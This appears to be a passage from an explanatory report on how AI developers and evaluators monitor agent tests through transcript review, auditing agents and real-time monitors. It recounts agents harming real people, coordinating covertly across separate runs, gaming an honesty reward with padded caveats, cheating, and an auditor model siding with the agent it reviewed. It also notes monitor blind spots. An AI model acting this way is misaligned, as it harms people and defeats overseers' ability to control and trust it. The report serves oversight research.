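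For tests that still need the internet, Anthropic wants a monitor that can reliably detect when the agent leaves its permitted scope and immediately halt the run. Halting the run limits the harm, but it also means the testers won't learn what the agent would have tried next. Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous abilities, no responsible experiment can be realistic enough to give strong evidence.

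### Looking without a list

Testers can also look for anything odd instead of checking for particular failures. They can read transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did, or have one AI system probe another.

Transcript review has found strategies that no test was designed to detect. AISI examined all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts after its security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28. Besides the attacks on real people, the review found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and used accounts and files the first agent had left behind. AISI had launched these as separate runs, so a tester who scored them one by one would have had no reason to look for cooperation.

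In February, Anthropic similarly discovered during training that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned the habit on tasks that did mention one. It was also padding its answers with disclaimers and caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the tasks, and resumed from an earlier version.

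Language models now do much of this reading, and they can read far more transcripts than people can. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Thaman found that models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was efficient. A review that relied on such explanations would miss the other 28%.

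Most of the omissions have been more ordinary. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. If a strategy appears in ten transcripts and reviewers read a random 5% of the full set, they have only a 40% chance of reading any of the ten. Anthropic monitored tests run by outside organisations least closely, and the incidents it reported in July happened in those tests.

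Even when a monitor notices something, people have to decide whether it matters, and they can fail to recognise evidence of a new strategy. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments as faulty while it overhauled them in April. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent using the message board in May, but those who dealt with the July outage did not realise what it meant.

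Testers can go further than reading transcripts by using an automated auditing agent, a language model that invents situations for another model, plays the users and tools, and follows up on anything suspicious. An auditor that searches through thousands of situations can reach some that no person would have thought of. Anthropic similarly has its models look for ways out of its sandboxes, under supervision, so that engineers can repair the weaknesses first.

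But an auditor also needs an objective that defines what counts as worrying. A vague definition will produce many false alarms, while a precise one will limit the search to strategies someone has already thought of. The situations the auditor sets up may also be unlike real use. Mythos 5 did serious harm far more often in Anthropic's simulated exercises, which were designed to draw out bad behaviour, than in the AISI test. A high rate in such exercises shows what a model can be led to do, but not how often it will do it. And when the auditor and the agent are similar models, the auditor may take the agent's side, as GPT-5.6 Sol tended to do when it labelled records for METR.

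Reviewing transcripts afterwards also comes too late if an agent can affect the real world. The unsanctioned actions in the AISI test began on July 25, 2026, three days before anyone noticed. Anthropic has therefore added a monitor that checks during the run for agents that probe aggressively, try to escape or unexpectedly reach the internet. It can block the action, end the run and alert a person. A monitor that looked only for these signs could still have missed the attacks on real people by AISI's agents, because they had permission to use the internet and did not try to break out of their sandbox. It could also have missed the first note in OpenAI's package store, because the agent that left it was using credentials OpenAI had given it.
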